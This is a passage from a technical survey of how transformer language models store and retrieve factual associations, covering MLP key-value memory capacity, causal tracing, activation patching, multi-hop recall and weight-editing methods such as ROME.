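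Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, reached the same growth rate with a simpler design. The title refers to Donald Hebb's rule that a connection strengthens when both its ends are active. Adding vkᵀ to a matrix does this. Their basic version leaves both input matrices of a three-matrix MLP random and writes the facts into the output matrix as a sum of values times keys, where the keys are now the neuron activation patterns. This effectively squares the overlaps, so Ruth's 0.6 becomes about 0.36.

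They also prove that one can rewrite any MLP exactly as a memory of this kind over a sufficiently varied set of inputs. Because this is true of every MLP, it is not evidence that trained models acquired their facts as a list of pairs.

An MLP inside a transformer receives its query from attention, which rarely delivers a clean key. In the two-pair example, Jordan's clean key, (1, 0), gives basketball a lead of 0.4 over baseball. If attention delivers (1, 0.5) instead, the two sports tie at 1. Garcia and colleagues inserted trained MLPs of increasing width into a small transformer. The MLPs stored all the facts as soon as every right answer had any lead, but the transformer answered reliably only once the smallest lead was well above zero. So a layer can contain a fact, by the usual mathematical definition, that the rest of the model cannot yet use.

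### How many bits a weight holds

The proofs give growth rates, but we have to measure how much models store in real training. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured this in *Physics of Language Models* using invented people. They gave each person a random name, pronoun, birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, then trained small models on biographies that stated these facts in varied sentences. Because the facts were random, a model could not infer them and had to store them.

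The choice of one university out of 300 contains log₂ 300, or 8.2 bits. All the attributes together come to 47.6 bits per person, plus a few bits for the name. A model gets full credit for an attribute if it predicts it with certainty. If it gives the right university a probability of one half, one of the 8.2 bits is still missing. For N people, the number of bits per weight is

R = [N log₂(N₀ / e^p₁) + N log₂(S₀ / e^p₂)] / P

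where N₀ is the number of possible names, S₀ the number of possible combinations of attributes, p₁ and p₂ the model's remaining prediction errors on names and attributes, and P the number of weights.

When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, models with 1 million to 500 million weights stored a maximum of about 2 bits of information per weight, and none exceeded 2.3. A model with 100 million weights could therefore hold nearly 4 million of these biographies. When each fact appeared 100 times, the maximum was about 1 bit per weight. Rounding the trained weights to 8 bits barely changed the capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per weight.

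Allen-Zhu and Li also removed the MLP layers. The remaining attention layers still stored about 2 bits per weight when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, but with 100 appearances, storage capacity fell by more than a third. Attention layers can therefore store facts too, though MLPs may well be where models usually store them.

Allen-Zhu and Li estimate from the 2-bit figure that a model with 7 billion weights could store more knowledge than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain. This estimate assumes very favourable training text. When they made seven-eighths of the training tokens junk, the models stored only one-twentieth as much about facts that appeared 100 times as they did without junk. When they also began each useful passage with a special marker, comparable to the name of a reliable website, the models stored half as much as without junk.

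Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, arrived at a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per weight. They trained GPT-style models on uniformly random data, which has no patterns to generalise from, and increased the amount of data until the models stopped retaining more information. They measured information about random sequences, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li counted facts that a model had to recognise across many wordings.

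*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the method of Morris and colleagues to another family of small transformers, using random labels, and found only 0.78 bits per weight, so there is evidently no universal constant. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which links the size of closed models to the facts they can produce, combines the older results into a range of 2 to 4 bits. That range is reasonable as an order of magnitude, but it puts two different quantities on one scale and does not include the 0.78 result.

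### Facts in the embeddings

The constructions above keep the keys fixed and write the facts into the weights that process them. Training can also change the keys. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can then store its facts in the embedding matrix, so that the MLP has to do very little.

On this account, the vector for Marie Curie is a sum of vectors for her attributes: one for being born in Warsaw, one for working in Paris, and so on. The answer to every question about her is already in her embedding, and the MLP only selects the part that the question asks for. In the proof, each relation has its own block of entries, all equal to 1 or −1. For each entry x, the MLP computes

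ReLU(x − f) − ReLU(−x − f)

It sets f to 0 in the block for the requested relation, which lets x through unchanged. In all other blocks f is at least 2, so both terms are zero and the block outputs zero. The MLP needs no information about Curie to do this.

For N subjects and R relations, the proof uses 6R log₂ N + 1 dimensions and an MLP whose width also grows only as R log N. Doubling the number of subjects adds 6R dimensions. Each new subject still needs its own row in the embedding matrix, and Ravfogel and colleagues note that the total number of weights is similar to that of earlier constructions. The advantage is that looking up a row takes almost no computation.

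The researchers then trained one-layer transformers on random facts to see whether training finds this solution. With 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, the models learned every fact in 128 dimensions. When the researchers fixed the embeddings at random values and trained everything else, the models needed 512 dimensions. The required width grew logarithmically with the number of subjects for learned embeddings, but as a power of that number for fixed ones.

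The most direct test replaced the facts after training. For each relation, Ravfogel and colleagues found a linear map that recovers the answer from a subject's embedding. They then made up a new set of random facts, used the maps to calculate embeddings that would encode them, and put these embeddings into the model without changing the MLP. The model answered questions about the new facts with what the paper calls "substantial accuracy", without retraining. If the MLP had stored the old facts, these answers should have been at chance. The same procedure gave results near chance in the models with fixed random embeddings, which had to store the facts in their MLP and attention weights.

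The two types of model also make different mistakes when they are too small to store all their facts. In a model with learned embeddings that answered 59 per cent of the questions correctly, 84 per cent of the errors were answers to a different question about the same subject, like giving Paris as Curie's birthplace. In a model with fixed embeddings and similar accuracy, the share was 39 per cent. With random guessing, it would be less than 1 per cent.

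### Chains of facts

A question such as "Who is the mother of the wife of x?" chains two facts together. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that a model needs many parameters to answer such questions at once. It can look up one fact per layer, but then the MLPs must store the facts, and their width grows as N × R. Alternatively, each subject's embedding can contain the answers to every chain, so that the MLPs only have to select the right one. With 16 relations and chains of four steps, that is 65,536 answers per subject. Ravfogel and colleagues also prove a lower bound that nearly matches these two extremes but is less tight for designs in between.

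Writing out the intermediate answers avoids the problem. Once the model has written the wife's name, the name is a token whose embedding supplies the next set of facts. One layer is then enough for a chain of any length k, and the dimension grows only as R log N + k. In experiments with 2,048 subjects, models that wrote out the steps were almost perfect on chains of up to four facts, while models that answered without the steps got much worse as the chains grew longer and the number of relations increased.

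### Which weights hold the facts?

| Account | Weights that hold the facts | What the other weights do |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | both MLP matrices, a few neurons per fact | attention selects the subject and relation |
| Nichani and colleagues, version without an MLP | value and output matrices of the attention heads | query and key matrices find the subject and relation |
| Dugan and colleagues | one of the MLP's two input matrices | the other input matrix is random, and the output matrix expands the code |
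| Garcia and colleagues, basic version | the MLP's output matrix | both input matrices are random |
| Ravfogel and colleagues | rows of the embedding matrix | the MLP selects the requested attribute |

In the version without an MLP, the heads turn "Canada" into a sum of all answers connected with Canada, and "capital" into a sum of all capitals. The model adds the two sums, and Ottawa scores highest because only it appears in both. This works only if no answer belongs to two relations. Otherwise, Warsaw and Paris would tie again. When Nichani and colleagues trained small transformers on such facts, the models could make up for a smaller MLP with more attention weights, or for fewer attention weights with a larger MLP.

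In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues performed roughly the opposite of the embedding-replacement test. They replaced the MLP in a one-layer transformer with one that stored different facts. The transformer then gave the new facts, and its prediction error on other tokens rose by only about 3 per cent. The facts were plainly in this model's MLP, but the researchers had designed it that way. They removed the residual connections and fixed some of the attention matrices, partly to keep attention from storing the facts itself.

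In the experiments of Ravfogel and colleagues, training could store associations in either the embeddings or the MLP, but every subject was a single token with its own row in the embedding matrix. Real names are different, since "Michael Jordan" is two tokens that also appear in other people's names. Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies also combined first, middle and last names, so no row belonged to one person, and the models must have stored most of those facts outside the embeddings.

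A real model could still use the geometric method if its early layers assembled a vector for the whole name. Ravfogel and colleagues looked for such vectors in five pretrained models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights. For each relation, they trained an activation classifier, a small model that predicts a property from activations, to predict the answer from the vector at the subject's tokens, and tested it on subjects it had not seen. In Llama 3.1 8B, classifiers at the best layer predicted the answer's first token correctly for 65 per cent of the questions about people. On a separate benchmark drawn from Wikipedia, restricted to facts the models knew, classifiers at the best layers of three models scored 53 to 55 per cent, compared with 14 to 18 per cent for always giving the most common answer.

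These preliminary results show that the vectors contain information about the answers, but not that the models use it. A classifier could also guess some answers, such as a person's language, from the style of the name. The information was weaker in the embeddings than in later layers. If those layers add attributes that the embeddings lack, their weights must hold the associations, and an MLP that works as a key-value memory could supply them. The two accounts may then describe different stages of the same process.

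### What training writes when words occur together

A model can get the next token right in several ways, whichever weights change. Nichani and colleagues found that a simplified transformer learns facts in two stages. It first learns which answers go with a relation and ignores the subject, so it answers a question about the capital of France with the capital of a random country. Later, it learns to link the answer to the particular subject.

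Even a link to the right subject may be of limited use. In *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, Zhang, Li and Wu (2024) taught pretrained models invented facts, such as that the capital of Andoria is Copperton and that Copperton is famous for its lions. One set of models read plain statements of each fact in ten different wordings. Another set read passages that stated it indirectly, such as one saying that Copperton is green, two other cities are red and blue, and the capital of Andoria is green. Because the colours changed from passage to passage, a model could not predict "green" from a link between Andoria and a colour and had to connect the two through Copperton.

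Both sets of models answered simple questions almost perfectly, but they differed on everything else. For Llama 3 8B, the percentages of correct answers were:

| Task | Plain statements | Indirect statements |
|---|---|---|
| Simple question | 100 | 100 |
| Multiple choice | 58.2 | 98.8 |
| Reversed question ("Which city is famous for its lion?") | 52.5 | 97.5 |
| Comparison that uses the fact | 65.0 | 84.0 |
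| Two facts in a chain | 38.8 | 92.5 |

After training on plain statements, the models gave "Copperton" about the same probability following "The capital city of Andoria is not" as following "The capital city of Andoria is". The associative memory may explain this, because each training step strengthens the link from whatever is in the query to "Copperton". The query always contained "Andoria" and "capital", and nothing in the training text penalized the model for ignoring a "not".

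Zhang and colleagues also restored the original weights of some layers to see which changes mattered. The simple answers that models had learned from plain statements depended mostly on changes to the middle layers. Multiple-choice performance depended on changes to the lowest third of layers, whichever text the model had read. This suggests that the models store narrow and flexible links in different layers, at least when they learn a few dozen new facts after their main training.

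Allen-Zhu and Li report that models trained on a single fixed biography per person can recite it but can answer almost no questions about it, while models trained on varied biographies can answer such questions after some training on questions. Ordinary training text presents common facts in far more ways than ten templates do, which probably helps models answer questions about those facts.

A model trained on pairs can also learn more than the pairs themselves. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues trained transformers on a network of up to 50,000 points, in which 10,000 separate paths led out from one centre. The models saw pairs of neighbouring points, in both directions, and the full paths to three-quarters of the endpoints. Given one of the remaining endpoints, they had to produce the path from the centre,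 beginning with the point farthest from the one in the prompt. A model that had stored only neighbouring pairs would have to chain several lookups before producing the first point. The models nevertheless got up to 100 per cent of the paths right.

They could do this because the embeddings had come to reflect distances across the whole network, including those between points that never appeared together. Noroozizadeh and colleagues argue that saving space does not explain this, since a plain table of neighbours can be just as compact. They trace a similar effect in a simpler model to a tendency of gradient descent to learn broad patterns, but they leave open whether this explains the effect in transformers. So far the evidence comes from artificial networks of points.

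## How a fact is retrieved while the model reads a prompt

When Llama 3 8B completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", it updates six residual-stream vectors in each of 32 layers. Any of these 192 vectors could carry the answer, and inspecting them does not show which ones the output depends on. Researchers test this by changing some activations while the model runs and measuring the effect on the answer.

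### Activation patching

Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), a study of a model that is not a transformer, happens to use Jordan as its example. The method takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads that Michael Jordan professionally played, and continues with "basketball". The experimenter saves all the activations.
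2. In the corrupted run, the prompt names Pelé instead, and the model answers "soccer".
3. In the patched run, the model reads the Pelé prompt again, but the experimenter replaces one activation with the saved one from the Jordan prompt. The model computes everything after that point as usual.

If "basketball" becomes likely again, the patched activation carried information about Jordan that the rest of the model could use. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) expresses the effect as a percentage:

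recovery = 100 × (P_patched − P_corrupted) / (P_clean − P_corrupted)

Each P is the probability of the original answer. If "basketball" has a probability of 80 per cent in the clean run, 2 per cent in the corrupted run and 41 per cent in the patched run, the recovery is 50 per cent. Repeating the patched run for every layer and position maps where the useful information is.

It is easy to read too much into such a map. A high score at layer 15 means that the vector there is enough to bring back the answer, but an earlier layer may have written the information.

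### Causal tracing in 2022

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) applied a version of this method, called causal tracing, to GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion weights. They added random noise to the name's embeddings instead of swapping the name. Over 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points.

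Restoring a clean vector at the final position in the last layers had a strong effect, as expected, since the model reads its answer from there. The new finding was an earlier site at the last token of the subject's name, where restoring the single vector at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, almost half of the loss.

Most of this effect came from the MLP layers. When Meng and colleagues restored only the MLP outputs at that token, across a run of neighbouring layers, they recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. When they restored clean vectors but kept the MLP outputs at that token corrupted, vectors from the lowest layers lost their effect, while vectors from higher layers kept it. The low-layer vectors evidently identified the subject but did not yet contain the information used at the final position, and the middle MLP layers added it.

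Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle MLP layers act as associative memories that retrieve properties of the subject, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact equally well. Later researchers have kept much of the first idea but found less support for the idea that a fact is stored in a single layer.

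### The standard account of recall

Causal tracing shows where information is, but not how it travels. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied this movement by blocking attention. If stopping the final position from attending to the name in certain layers makes the answer worse, important information normally moves between those positions in those layers. They used about 1,200 prompts each for GPT-2 and GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, all of which the models completed correctly.

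Blocking the words that express the relation lowered the answer's probability by 35 to 45 per cent. Blocking the subject in later layers lowered it by up to 60 per cent. The final position therefore receives information about the relation before information about the subject.

In Beckmann's idealised walk-through of "Michael Jordan plays", an attention head first copies a "Michael" feature to the position of "Jordan". An MLP layer there then combines the two into a "Michael Jordan" feature.

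MLP layers then add many attributes at the same position, which Geva and colleagues call enrichment. To see what the vector contained, they applied the unembedding matrix to it as though it had come from the last layer, and looked at the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For the American football player Joe Montana, GPT-J's list included "football", "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired". They also measured what share of these tokens, excluding common words, appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50 per cent, compared with 4.1 per cent for the average of the name's token embeddings in GPT-2. Cancelling the output of ten consecutive early MLP layers cut the share by about 88 per cent, while cancelling attention output in the same way cut it by less than 30 per cent.

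Finally, attention heads move the requested attribute to the final position. In 68 per cent of the GPT-2 prompts, at least one attention layer added a vector there whose top-scoring token was the model's answer. That token had ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector, so the heads selected it rather than copying the strongest token. The heads may also supply part of the answer themselves. In 30 per cent of these cases, the weights of at least one head linked one of the subject's tokens to the answer.

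The evidence for this account is good but incomplete. Applying the unembedding matrix to an intermediate layer gives only an approximate reading, which is least reliable in early layers. For nearly a third of the prompts, no attention layer was found to extract the answer. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) still calls the broad account canonical, but describes several mechanisms whose contributions to an answer are summed.

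### Looking up attributes before the question

In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" and "Michael Jordan was born in", the vectors at "Jordan" are identical in every layer, because a token's vector cannot depend on later tokens. A lookup at the name therefore has to produce attributes that could answer many different questions. This is why a lookup at Montana's name would retrieve his league and his retirement even when the prompt asks only what position he played. The model could instead do the lookup at the end of the prompt.

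Words that come before the name can influence what the model retrieves. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, studied prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", whose answer depends on the year. In four models with about 8 billion weights each, they copied the vector at the name's last token from a prompt with one year into a prompt with another. This raised the score of the answer for the first year, lowered the score of the answer for the second, and barely changed the scores of answers for other years. A general vector for the year, estimated from other subjects, produced at most a quarter of this effect, so the year had mostly changed what the model retrieved about that person.

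Information about the year also reached the final position directly, where upper MLP layers used it to make the right answer more likely. The model used both routes for most prompts. It therefore doesn't work out the whole answer at the name, even when the information it needs is available there.

### Relations as linear maps

If the subject's vector already contains the attribute, getting it out may be simple. Hernandez and colleagues tested this by replacing most of the model's remaining computation with one matrix and one fixed vector. Kowshik and Feucht (2024), in *Factual Association*, explain the method. For a given relation, such as the instrument a musician plays, the approximation is

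o ≈ Ws + b

Here, s is the subject's vector in an early or middle layer, and o is the vector the model decodes into its answer. The same W and b should map Miles Davis to "trumpet" and John Coltrane to "saxophone".

Hernandez and colleagues calculated W without training it. For each of a few examples, they made a table of how much each number in o changes when each number in s changes slightly, and W is the average of these tables. The vector b makes up the difference between Ws and the model's actual output.

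How well this works depends on the relation. The map from an occupation to the gender the model associates with it, which is a statistical pattern rather than a fact, matched the model's behaviour very closely. The map from a company to its chief executive was much less accurate, so the model must do something more complicated for that relation.

A good fit alone would not show that the model uses anything like W. The causal test was to run the map backwards. To make the model say that Miles Davis plays the guitar, they added

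Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

to his vector, where o is the output for trumpet and o′ the output for guitar. This changed the answer slightly more reliably than replacing his whole vector with that of a guitarist. The result fits the standard account well, since an attention head is itself a linear map once its attention weights are fixed.

### Newly learned facts can take two pathways

Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dynamic Weight Grafting* that patching and blocking cannot distinguish a component that retrieves a fact from one that only passes it on, because replacing an activation also erases everything that earlier layers had put into it. They change the weights instead of the activations. They finetune a model on new facts, training it further after its main training, and then use the finetuned weights at some token positions and the original weights at the others.

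Most of the facts were about invented films, such as which two actors appeared together in one. If the finetuned weights process only the first actor's name, the model can answer only by adding the new fact to the name's vectors. If they process only the final position, the name's vectors contain nothing about the new film, so the model has to look up the fact there.

Both pathways worked. Four models came close to the accuracy of a fully finetuned model when they used finetuned weights at the name and the final position. An answer counted as correct if it was among the five most probable tokens. Accuracy was close to zero when the finetuned weights were used everywhere except those two positions. For some models and sentences, one of the two positions alone was enough.

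The late lookup was much stronger in Llama 3 and Google's open model Gemma than in the older GPT-2 XL and Pythia. This may partly explain why the early studies, which used GPT-2 and GPT-J, emphasized the name so much. In Llama 3 and Gemma, the late lookup depended mostly on MLP layers near the end of the model and on the matrices that write the attention heads' results into the residual stream. Geva and colleagues had found attention more important than MLP layers at this stage. But learning a few invented facts from repeated templates differs from the main training, and both pathways were weaker when Nief and colleagues used Wikipedia articles about twenty recent films.

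### Several paths to the same fact

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked more closely at enrichment by asking which layers have to process the name before the model can answer. Their test case was "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the models complete with "German".

They first found the layer by which the model has finished processing the name, by freezing the name's vectors from a given layer onwards and checking whether the model still gave the same answer. Next they looked for layers the model could do without. They sent Merkel's vectors straight from one layer to a later one and filled the layers in between with activations from a prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German" and not "English", the skipped layers were unnecessary. Repeating this gave a path, a set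 of layers that together suffice for the answer. They then searched for alternative paths, allowing these to end in deeper layers.

The averages below come from 2,000 prompts per model. Layers are numbered from zero, and path lengths include the embedding.

| Hochman and colleagues' results | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 32 | 36 |
| Length of the main path | 5.9 | 8.0 |
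| Layer where the main path ends | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| Main paths that skip at least one layer | 33% | 79% |
| Prompts with a different, alternative path | 80% | 83% |
| Length of the alternative path | 9.5 | 10.5 |
| Layer where the alternative path ends | 13.9 | 18.1 |

Retrieving the fact takes more than one layer, and those layers need not be adjacent. For about a third of the prompts, the researchers could join the beginning of one path to the end of the other and still get the right answer.

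The finished vector also doesn't always contain everything the model needs. When Hochman and colleagues supplied only the vector from the end of the main path and took all earlier ones from the other prompt, Llama failed on 44.5 per cent of the prompts and Qwen on 56 per cent. Later positions must also have been reading the name's vectors at intermediate stages. This makes it hard to say when retrieval is complete, and may also help explain why the best layer for editing a fact is often not the one that causal tracing identifies.

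The search tried only some combinations of layers, so there may be many more paths. But a path that works when an experimenter forces the model to use it may play no role in an ordinary run. Hochman and colleagues leave open whether the model normally uses the deeper paths or they are only remnants of training. The depth of these paths depends on the method. When the researchers stopped feeding in activations from the other prompt, the alternative paths in Llama ended at layer 17.7 on average, instead of 13.9.

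### Two facts in a row

Some questions require the model to retrieve one fact and use it to find another. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 Anthropic model, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", even though the prompt never mentions Texas.

Researchers have used attribution graphs to show what influences what as a model processes a single prompt. A graph's nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features and the possible output tokens. An arrow between two nodes shows how strongly one directly raises or lowers the other. To obtain the features, the researchers train a substitute for the model's MLP layers that builds the layers' output from a small number of features in a large learned dictionary. They then remove the weakest nodes from the graph and group similar features by hand.

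In the Dallas graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while the word "capital" activates features that favour naming a capital city. Together these favour "Austin". Another arrow runs directly from Dallas to "Austin", so the model combines a two-step lookup with a simple association between the two cities. To check the intermediate step, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features in the original model with features for California, and the model answered "Sacramento".

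An attribution graph takes the attention weights from the original run as given, so it shows what information the heads moved but not why they attended where they did. The substitute also reproduces the MLP layers imperfectly, and the graph marks the missing part only as error. Lindsey and colleagues judged that their graphs gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The Dallas example is good evidence that a model can retrieve two facts in sequence within one run, but it does not show how often models do so.

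### Why memorised facts fail to reach reasoning

Models often answer two simple questions correctly and still fail on the question that combines them. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes a study in which Llama 2 models reliably retrieved the intermediate answer but often did not use it in the second step.

One explanation is that the model finds the intermediate answer too late. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on 40,000 made-up facts and on two-step questions that drew on 95 per cent of them. The model could eventually answer new two-step questions, but only if the second fact was among those 95 per cent, whether or not the first was.

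In this model, the intermediate answer was ready by layer 5, so only the upper layers were left to look up the second fact. But if the model had seen a fact only on its own, the lower layers had always looked it up, and the upper layers had learned only to turn the result into an output. Zhang and colleagues then made the upper four layers share their weights with the lower four, so the intermediate answer went through the same lookup again. Accuracy rose from near chance to 97 per cent when only the second fact was new to two-step questions, and to 84 per cent when both facts were. Writing out the intermediate answer probably helps for a similar reason.

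The same problem appears in pretrained models that learn new facts through finetuning. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, taught six models facts such as which drug targets a certain protein. The models memorised at least 97 per cent of the facts but answered only 5 to 18 per cent of the questions that required combining two of them.

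Dai and colleagues then copied the vectors for the entity in the question from one layer to another within the same run. With the best choice of layers, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the biomedical questions from 12 to 50 per cent. Copying vectors for an unrelated fact gave only 19 per cent. The copies that helped moved vectors from early or late layers to middle ones. So the models had stored many of the facts in a usable form, but in layers where the two-step computation could not use them. The 50 per cent is an upper limit, because the researchers needed the correct answers to find the best layers. In a more practical test, they trained a middle layer to resemble a later one during finetuning. This nearly doubled accuracy on chained questions in two smaller Qwen models and needed no copying afterwards.

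The layers where a model needs a new fact depend on whether it uses that fact first or second in a chain of reasoning. In *How do language models generalize to implications of facts*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt finetuned OLMo 7B, an open model, on facts such as "John Doe lives in Tokyo". The model could then work out what language people speak in John Doe's city. This required the new fact first and depended on weight changes in early layers. When the new fact linked a city to a person and the question started from a landmark in that city, the model needed the new fact second, and the important changes were in late layers.

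A model can also fail to retrieve a new fact in a one-step question just because of the wording. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, trained two copies of a small model on the same invented capitals, always in the form "The capital of X is Y". One copy had earlier been trained on other facts in five formats, including questions, commands and labels such as "Capital of A: B", and the other on those facts only as statements. Both copies completed the original sentence almost perfectly. When prompted with "- Capital of X:", which was not in either copy's training, the first gave the right capital 97.7 per cent of the time and the second never did.

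The second copy had still learned the capitals. When Jang and colleagues replaced its vector just before the answer with the one from the original sentence, accuracy on the list format rose from 0 to 96 per cent. Replacing the vector at the country's name had no effect. One direction accounted for much of the difference, and it worked almost as well when the researchers derived it from questions about birth years. It therefore carried little information about any particular capital and mainly put the final position into a state from which the model could retrieve what it had learned.

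## What editing and disabling parts of a model show about where facts are kept

Activation patching affects a single run of a model, while changing the weights affects every later run and so can test a stronger claim. If certain weights hold the link between Michael Jordan and basketball, rewriting them should change the model's answer about his sport, and disabling them should remove it. Researchers have tried both, but the results are harder to interpret than they look, mainly because an edit can make a model give a new answer without changing whatever produced the old one.

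### Rank-one editing

After causal tracing pointed to the middle MLP layers, Meng and colleagues tested the finding by writing new facts into one of those layers. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the layer's output matrix W as an associative memory. The keys are the neuron activations that enter the matrix, and the values are the vectors that come out. To make a model answer that Jordan played baseball, an experimenter would do the following:

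1. Choose a key for the subject. The model reads text ending in "Michael Jordan", and the experimenter records the neuron activations at the last token of the name. Because earlier words affect these activations, the key k\* is an average over about 50 short random openings.
2. Compute a value. Gradient descent searches for a vector v\* that makes "baseball" likely when it replaces the layer's output at that token. A penalty keeps the model's predictions after "Michael Jordan is a" close to what they were.
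3. Add one column times one row to the matrix:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The column Λ is the gap between the desired output and the current one, scaled so that the new matrix returns exactly v\* for k\*. C is the covariance of the keys, KKᵀ, where the columns of K are the keys already in use. No list of those keys exists, so Meng and colleagues estimated C from the model's activations on Wikipedia text.

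The earlier two-pair memory shows why the formula needs C. Jordan's key was (1, 0) and Babe Ruth's was (0.6, 0.8). If the row were Jordan's key, Ruth's output would shift by 0.6 times the correction meant for Jordan. Here C⁻¹k\* is (1, −0.75), which has a dot product of 1 with Jordan's key and 0 with Ruth's, so the edit doesn't change Ruth's output. Kowshik and Feucht call this the "unskewed" direction of the key. When there are more keys than dimensions, no row can have a dot product of 0 with all the other keys, and the formula only minimises the total squared change in their outputs.

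Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements they compiled for the purpose. An edit succeeds if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one. The paraphrase test checks the same thing with reworded prompts. The neighbourhood test checks that similar subjects which share the old answer still keep it. For example, after an edit that moves Paris out of France, the model should still place Marseille in France. Randomly chosen facts are a poor test of damage, because on an older benchmark that used them, accuracy on those facts stayed between 23 and 25 per cent with every editing method the researchers tried.

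These are the percentages for 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL:

| Method | Success | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Finetuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Finetuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

After ordinary finetuning, the model often gave the new answer for neighbouring subjects too, and after limited finetuning it often failed on paraphrases. ROME did well on both. It worked best when applied at the last token of the subject's name in the middle layers, roughly where causal tracing had found its early site. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that those layers store the facts.

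### Side effects and missing consequences

Editing one fact can change more than one of a model's answers. After Meng and colleagues changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. It still described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as working in astronomy, as it had before the edit. The vaccine claim fits Curie's new field but was not part of the edit, and Meng and colleagues warn that edited models produce plausible new claims that are probably false.

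Other facts that should change with an edit do not. ROME edits work in only one direction, so changing the model's answer about the Space Needle's location doesn't change its answer about Seattle's iconic landmark. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites findings by Cohen and colleagues (2023) and Zhong and colleagues (2023) that edits often fail to carry over to logically related facts. This is unsurprising given how models chain facts together. ROME writes to one layer and uses a key taken from the subject's name. When a model reaches Jordan only as an intermediate answer, it may look him up in a different layer or with a different key.

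Early editing methods also damaged models' general abilities. Barez and colleagues report substantial side effects for ROME and its successor MEMIT, which spreads edits over several layers and can insert thousands of facts at once. ROME's covariance term limits the average disturbance, but *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) notes that ROME has no explicit mechanism for preserving other facts in the matrix. AlphaEdit restricts each update to directions that barely overlap with the keys of the facts it is meant to preserve, much as the corrected row avoided Ruth's key. According to Barez and colleagues, AlphaEdit and another recent method, CrispEdit, have largely reduced the side effects. But protecting other facts does not solve the problem of missing consequences, because some of those facts should change with the edit.

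### Tracing a fact does not predict where to edit it

If a fact is in a particular layer, one would expect edits to work best there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked this one fact at a time. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly and used causal tracing to measure how much of the right answer's lost probability the MLP outputs around each layer could restore. They then edited each fact with ROME at nine different layers and scored the edit by

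(P_after − P_before) / (1 − P_before)

where P is the probability of the new answer. A score of 1 means that the edit raised this probability as far as it could go.

At layer 6, the usual choice for GPT-J, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. Tracing placed many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that ROME and MEMIT normally edit, yet editing within that range still worked. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in scores, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 per cent.

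The case is a little weaker than these percentages suggest. Average scores were above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, so there was very little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Layer choice then explained 58.5 per cent of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 points. Tracing helped most clearly when the task was to make the model produce the correct answer from a prompt with a noisy subject, which is almost the same as causal tracing.

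Meng and colleagues saw agreement between tracing and editing in averages over many facts. The middle layers can be the best place to edit on average even if tracing an individual fact doesn't help in choosing where to edit it. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) supports this reading, since it found that most facts have the same best editing layer despite their different content. Even the average agreement depends on the model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* compares tracing with editing in two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Across groups of layers, the rank correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA and 0.33 in Dream, where edits worked well over a much wider range of layers than tracing identified.

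*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) describes mainstream editing methods as still changing the output matrices of early MLP layers. That choice is reasonable if the edits work, but it is no longer good evidence that the facts were stored there.

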